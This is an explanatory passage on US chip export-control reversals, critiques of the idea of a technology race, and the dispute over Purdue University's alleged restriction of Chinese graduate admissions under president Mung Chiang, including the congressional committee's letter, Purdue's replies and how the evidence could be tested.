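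Washington's changes of course have made the long-run problem worse. It curbed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 officials relaxed the licensing rules. The most advanced chips remained off limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended such sales in July 2025 by saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That could work only if they expected the supply to last. These reversals give Chinese companies good reason to buy H200s while they can and to invest in domestic chips as well. The United States therefore gives up some of the control's benefit without removing China's incentive to replace American suppliers.

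Beijing called the November rules "economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures." Even if the rules work, they mainly give the United States more time, and companies have delayed several of the American fabs meant to take advantage of it. ITIF and Huang criticized the policy, not Chiang.

### Objections to the idea of a race

Other critics think the idea of two countries racing for technological leadership is misleading. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that how widely a country uses a new technology matters most. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) contrasts his approach with theories that focus on the moment of invention. Ding has also criticised "techno-nationalism", the habit of treating the nation-state as the basic unit for understanding technology, although he doesn't claim that borders no longer matter.

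Chiang's five steps support Ding's point about interdependence, since no country has all of them. But interdependence also makes export controls effective. Washington could stop a Taiwanese foundry from serving Huawei only because the foundry needed American technology. Ding's emphasis on the spread of technology also suits the part of Chiang's programme that is unrelated to controls. A country needs many trained engineers to put a technology to wide use, and Chiang has spent most of his effort on training them.

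Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity*, published in August 2026, objects on more political grounds that technology companies use the fear of China to escape regulation at home. It opens with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who compared work on AI to the race for the atomic bomb in a 2024 treatise and later ran an AI hedge fund. AI investors do gain when governments treat AI's growth as a matter of national survival, but that doesn't make the rivalry imaginary, and the same fear has produced rules that Nvidia doesn't want. The magazine's supporters could fairly answer that export licences do nothing to address Americans' concerns about privacy or monopoly.

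Neither Ding nor *Jacobin* is responding to Chiang, who has asked for subsidies and training rather than lighter regulation. But the second objection is somewhat relevant to the institute he co-founded. At the 2025 forum, chip companies met the lawmakers and officials who decide on their subsidies and export licences. One of those companies helped arrange the event, which was devoted to making sure that "trusted technology wins".

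## Research security and Chinese students at Purdue

Research security, which means keeping sensitive research from foreign governments and militaries, became urgent at Purdue in March 2025, when a congressional committee asked Chiang for information about the university's Chinese students. By December, faculty and applicants were alleging that Purdue had almost stopped admitting Chinese graduate students, though the university denies having a ban.

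### The committee's letter and Purdue's reply

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Chiang and five other university presidents on 19 March 2025. He called the student visa system a "Trojan horse for Beijing" and accused universities of putting tuition income ahead of national security. He cited a Harvard study in which only 25% of Chinese graduate students intended to settle in the West. Another 25% planned to go home as soon as they graduated, and nearly half planned to return after working for a period. He asked where Purdue's Chinese students had studied before, who funded them and what they were researching.

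Provost Patrick Wolfe, the university's chief academic officer, sent a 47-page reply by the 1 April deadline. In *Response to the Committee’s March 18th Request for Information and Questions*, Wolfe (2025) agreed that American campuses were "soft targets" for espionage but gave figures that undercut parts of Moolenaar's case. Purdue kept the reply private until October, when local journalist Dave Bangert obtained it through a public records request.

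The main campus had 2,183 Chinese students, including those from Hong Kong and Macau. Of these, 783 were undergraduates, 256 were master's or professional students and 1,144 were doctoral students. Bangert (2025) gives the doctoral figure as 1,444, a slip that would make the total 2,483. Chinese students made up 10.8% of all graduate students, 20.5% of doctoral students and 35.2% of graduate students in computer science.

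The 1,400 graduate students brought in 8% of graduate tuition revenue, or 0.3% of the university's operating revenue. That is far from the financial dependence Moolenaar described, although it leaves out the undergraduates, who all paid their own tuition. Most of the graduate students paid no tuition because they held university jobs, usually as research or teaching assistants. In autumn 2024, 402 of them, or 28.7%, did some work on federally funded projects. Wolfe said they had first passed the vetting for each project, and that Purdue restricted access to export-controlled work.

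Of the 296 Chinese graduates in the class of 2023 who reported their plans, ten, or 3%, went back to China. This is far below the 25% in the Harvard study, but it covers only their first step after graduation, so someone who works in California for three years and then moves to Shanghai counts as having stayed. The figure suggests that American employers and universities are usually the first to benefit from a Purdue degree, but it doesn't measure how long they benefit.

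### New rules and a favourable report

On 30 June 2025 Purdue issued a policy that combined federal and state rules on "foreign adversary nations" in one document. Purdue University's *Foreign Adversary Nations (III.B.7)* (2025) requires the chief financial officer's approval for contracts with organisations from those countries. It also restricts gifts and forbids employees to join the countries' recruitment programmes or transfer intellectual property there. The policy binds employees and university departments and has no provision on admissions. Purdue also revised its wider research security programme from 1 August. According to Purdue University's *Research Security Program (I.A.6)*, the programme's framework comes partly from the CHIPS and Science Act, so the law that helped to pay for Indiana's chip plant also affects who may take part in research.

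Purdue added a clause on visiting scholars on 18 September. A day later, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *From Ph.D. to PLA*, its findings on the six universities. In it, the Republican majority commended Purdue's "forward-leaning approach" as an example to others and credited the university with a ban on visiting scholars "from foreign adversary nations". The policy itself bars scholars funded by such a nation or by an organisation from one. A Chinese scholar with an American grant could therefore still visit Purdue, although the committee's summary implies otherwise.

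The praise followed sharp criticism. Purdue had no formal partnerships with Chinese institutions, but it had told the committee about 16 visiting faculty from China and six of its own professors on sabbatical there. The committee described the visitors as embedded in "critical research departments" and named engineering, computer science and physics. Wolfe's list also includes visitors in philosophy, animal sciences, and art and design. One of the 16 was an undergraduate.

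The committee also described an unnamed university where 402 Chinese students were paid from federal grants. It said that was enough people to crew two navy destroyers. The numbers match Purdue's exactly. The committee called the students' work "sensitive research", but Wolfe's reply shows only that the government paid for it, and 29 of the 402 were in the College of Agriculture.

The committee's evidence of military links came from the students' earlier education. Purdue had students from six of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", Chinese universities that specialise in military research. Wolfe reported fewer than ten from each, so at most 54 of the 2,183 students came from these universities. The committee also counted 28 universities that a Chinese defence agency helps to run. These include Peking and Tsinghua, which teach far more than weapons science, so a degree from one of them is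 much weaker evidence of military links.

WBAA's *Congressional report cites Purdue in push for tighter limits on Chinese students* notes that the committee described no confirmed case of espionage at any of the six universities. The committee had mostly compared lists of institutions, a method unlikely to catch a spy, so the lack of a confirmed case doesn't clear the universities. But it does mean the case against Purdue's students rested on where they had come from rather than on anything they had done. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat on the committee, told the station that the majority had excluded his party from the whole report.

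### The refused applicants

The dispute covers two admissions cycles. In the first, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Purdue Allegedly Rejecting Chinese, Other Grad Students* (2025), a Chinese applicant received a research assistantship offer in February 2025, which secured his funding. In April or May, the admissions office told him it had denied his application. He already had an American master's degree, had moved to West Lafayette and signed a lease, and had turned down other universities. The letter gave no reason beyond the strength of the competition.

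In Inside Higher Ed's account, the often-repeated figure of more than 100 withdrawn offers comes from the same anonymous applicant. He said he had learned through social media that at least 100 other Chinese students had also lost their offers. The number may be right, but Purdue has not confirmed it.

Whether Purdue withdrew offers or never made them depends on what counts as an offer. Mapes (2026) explains in *Letter with over 300 signatures demands reported ban of international students* that a department chooses its students and sends its choices to the provost's office, which usually approves them. The university can therefore say it refused applications that were still pending. That distinction would matter in a contract dispute, but it matters less to someone who gave up a place elsewhere because the final approval had always been a formality.

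The refusals came after the committee's letter and before the June policy, at a tense time nationally. On 28 May Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, as Ambrose (2025) reported in *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students*. President Trump later said he would welcome more students from China. Purdue had said on 21 April, in *Resources for Purdue community members with visa questions*, that admitted international applicants were accepting their places at a rate similar to earlier years. But that rate excludes applicants the university refused, so it doesn't show how many were turned away.

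The second allegation concerns students applying for autumn 2026. Faculty members said administrators had told admissions committees that the university was "highly unlikely" to approve anyone from China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Cuba or North Korea. Kieran Hilmer, a teaching assistant and a leader of the graduate workers' group GROW, said administrators gave the instruction only by word of mouth. The Lafayette *Journal & Courier*, which broke the story, relied on four faculty members from different departments who feared retribution. Their accounts are better evidence than a rumour on social media, but outsiders can't question them or see what they were told.

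GROW and other campus groups sent the trustees an open letter with 337 signatures, 107 of them anonymous. They asked Purdue to put its policy in writing, name the administrators responsible, disclose how many students it had turned away and restore those students' places. An Asian faculty group also demanded that the university reverse the restrictions, according to NextShark's *Asian faculty demand Purdue reverse restrictions on Chinese graduate admissions*. In January 2026 some faculty called on Wolfe to resign, listing admissions among 16 grievances. The administration replied that only six of more than 2,000 professors had made the request and that Wolfe would stay.

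### Three conditions joined by "and"

Purdue did not comment when the story broke in December. Wolfe later told Bangert that there was no ban, and on 2 March 2026 the university published *Clarification on admissions in light of recent misreporting in certain media*, which made four numbered points. The first was that offers already going out showed there was no "ban of applicants" from countries of concern. This answers the claim that Purdue admits nobody from those countries, but a few offers would still be consistent with the claim that approval is "highly unlikely".

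The fourth point gives a rule for applicants outside the United States. Purdue says it needs to vet them before making an offer if they are

- (a) under an obligation to the national security laws of a country of concern, and
- (b) from an institution on a US sanctions list or the Entity List, and
- (c) applying to study sensitive technologies.

Since "and" joins the conditions, the rule applies only to applicants who meet all three. The first covers practically every Chinese citizen, because the laws in question apply to citizens generally, so nearly all the narrowing comes from the second and third. The rule calls for vetting applicants who meet all three, not refusing them. The table applies the rule to some invented applicants, using Beihang University, which is one of the Seven Sons and is on the Entity List.

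| Applicant | Purdue's stated rule | Alleged practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in China, from Beihang, aerospace engineering | Vetting before an offer | Approval highly unlikely |
| Chinese citizen in China, from Beihang, history | No special vetting | Approval highly unlikely |
| Chinese citizen in China, from an unlisted university, computer science | No special vetting | Approval highly unlikely |
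| Chinese citizen in Indiana with an American master's degree, engineering | No special vetting | Approval highly unlikely |
| German citizen in Germany, from Beihang, aerospace engineering | No special vetting | No obstacle |

The applicant who spoke to Inside Higher Ed resembles the fourth case. He was already in Indiana, so the rule as written could not have been the reason for refusing him. Purdue may have had another reason, or it may have adopted the rule after refusing him, since the statement gives no starting date. Nationality still matters under the stated rule, because a German graduate of Beihang (the last row) would not need vetting. If the concern were only what people had learned at Beihang, or whom they knew there, that graduate would need vetting too.

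A reader could also take (a), (b) and (c) as three separate groups that each need vetting. The first group alone would then include every Chinese applicant abroad, and the rule would be close to what the critics describe. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, but a cautious administrator might still apply the broader one. Purdue could clarify the rule with one sentence.

It had a chance to do so three weeks later, when University Senate members asked why the graduate office was refusing outstanding applicants whom departments had recommended. Administrators answered in Purdue University's *University Senate Questions and Administrative Responses* (2026) that offers are "institutional contracts" and need a basic institutional process. When asked how Purdue would guarantee that it wouldn't turn applicants down because of their national origin, the administration referred the questioner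 to the statement of 2 March.

### What would decide between the accounts

The best test would be to compare the applicants departments recommended with those the provost's office approved, by citizenship, for each year since 2023. The comparison should also separate applicants in the United States from those abroad, and applicants from listed universities from the rest. If Purdue follows its stated rule, Chinese applicants from unlisted universities should be approved about as often as Indian or Korean applicants with similar records. If the faculty members are right, the approval rate for these Chinese applicants should have fallen sharply in 2025 and stayed low in every field, including those with no security interest.

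Moolenaar had asked Purdue for a breakdown of applicants, admissions and enrolments by country. Purdue could publish these figures without identifying anyone by hiding every count below ten, as it did in its reply to Congress. Emails or meeting notes from the admissions office would also help, particularly in showing who gave the instruction and when.

Enrolment totals are a much poorer guide. *A welcome note from Provost Wolfe* (Wolfe, 2026) counts nearly 2,000 new graduate students for autumn 2026, but that total cannot show where they came from. Even a steep fall in Chinese enrolment would prove little by itself. *Colleges report declines in international enrollment amid federal restrictions* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that nearly six in ten American colleges lost foreign graduate students that autumn. Some of the missing students will have failed to get visas or chosen another country.

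The evidence so far suggests a restriction broader than the rule Purdue has published. The faculty accounts agree, and the one refusal described in detail falls outside the rule. WVXU's *Purdue President Mung Chiang departs for Northwestern* (2026) goes further, citing the *Journal & Courier*, the student newspaper and *Science* to report that the university "effectively blocked" Chinese students from a number of graduate programmes. But these reports may share some of the same anonymous sources, and none of the evidence shows a ban on every Chinese applicant.

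### Security, law and the loss of talent

The best security argument for Purdue is that the government's visa vetting may have failed, which would give a university good reason to add its own check. In Purdue's reply to the committee, Wolfe had said that the university enrolled only students whom the US government had already vetted for visas. But the committee then found students at all six universities from institutions that a 2020 presidential order was meant to exclude, and it blamed the Biden administration for not enforcing the order. The committee also argued that openly published research can be risky, because people in a laboratory see raw data and early results long before publication.

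This supports the rule of 2 March, which applies to much the same people as the 2020 order. It doesn't support refusing a Chinese historian, or an engineer whose previous university has no military ties. Hilmer argues that Purdue had no reason to act alone, because students already go through visa vetting and need further clearance for national security work. He is right that laboratories can restrict access by project, but the committee had found the visa vetting inadequate.

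Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, but Purdue stresses that the law protects "persons in the U.S." That argument may help the university with applicants in China, but it doesn't help with those already in the United States, and Hilmer says many of the people refused were already there. The open letter also appeals to Purdue's own equal opportunity policy, and its signatories add that Purdue has no authority to declare people a security threat because of their nationality. The charge of discrimination is stronger than the charge that Purdue exceeded its authority, because a university can be selective in admissions without declaring anyone a security threat.

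Some defenders care less about security than about which students a public university should serve. The College Fix's *Purdue should be for kids from Santa Claus, Indiana* argues that public universities should favour Americans whether or not the allegations are true. The committee likewise treated every funded place for a Chinese student as a possible loss to an American. In its March statement, Purdue similarly welcomed a rise in the share of students who applied from within the United States. Favouring Americans is a legitimate aim for a state university, but it would justify limits on all foreign students and can't explain why Chinese students should fare worse than South Korean ones.

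Losing talent is the objection most relevant to Chiang's own programme, because he has warned of a shortage of chip engineers. Chinese students made up 24.2% of Purdue's graduate students in electrical and computer engineering, the field closest to chip design, and nearly all the graduates who reported their plans stayed in the United States at first. They could not fill defence jobs reserved for citizens, but they could work at most chip companies. Hilmer warned that applicants from everywhere would ask why they should trust an offer from Purdue. That distrust depends more on late refusals than on the policy itself. A university that published strict rules before the application deadline would still lose some good students, but it would not strand any.

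### Chiang's part and the reaction at Northwestern

Chiang's personal role in these events is hard to identify. Moolenaar addressed the letter to him, but Wolfe signed the reply and dealt with the press, and Purdue published the March statement without a signature. Nobody has publicly identified the administrators who spoke to the admissions committees. As president, Chiang was responsible for the university's conduct, but that doesn't show that he devised the policy or what he thought of it.

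His critics object to this distance. *Should Chiang stay?* (2026), an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Campus Citizen, accused him of trying to "survive through compliance" and contrasted him with his predecessor, Mitch Daniels, who had spoken up over Beijing's intimidation of Chinese students. The comparison is a little unfair, since Daniels was confronting a foreign government and Chiang would have had to defy his own. The risk was also real, since the Trump administration cancelled a $34.9 million grant to Purdue, though that was over diversity programmes.

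The dispute came up again after Northwestern announced Chiang's appointment on 18 May 2026. Within days, its student newspaper, The Daily Northwestern (2026), was asking people at Purdue about him. Some praised his energy and his skill at bringing in companies. Stephanie Masta, a professor and former university senator, called him "very risk averse" and said that "silence is complicity". Isaiah Brown of the campus Young Democratic Socialists felt "blindsided" by the reports of refusals under a president who had himself come from China to study. Brown also said Purdue had "completely cut off" people from China and other Asian countries, a broader claim than the faculty members had made.

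Federal pressure on universities grew after Chiang left Purdue. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties and end the "problematic" ones or risk losing money (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *What to Know About the Pentagon’s Crackdown on Universities’ Foreign Research Ties*). By late October, 30 colleges had reported taking more than 80 steps towards ending such ties (The Star, 2026, *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon’s push*). Closing a joint programme can also cost students and researchers opportunities, but it doesn't require a university to judge each applicant by nationality. Purdue had told Congress in 2025 that it had no institutional partnerships left in China.
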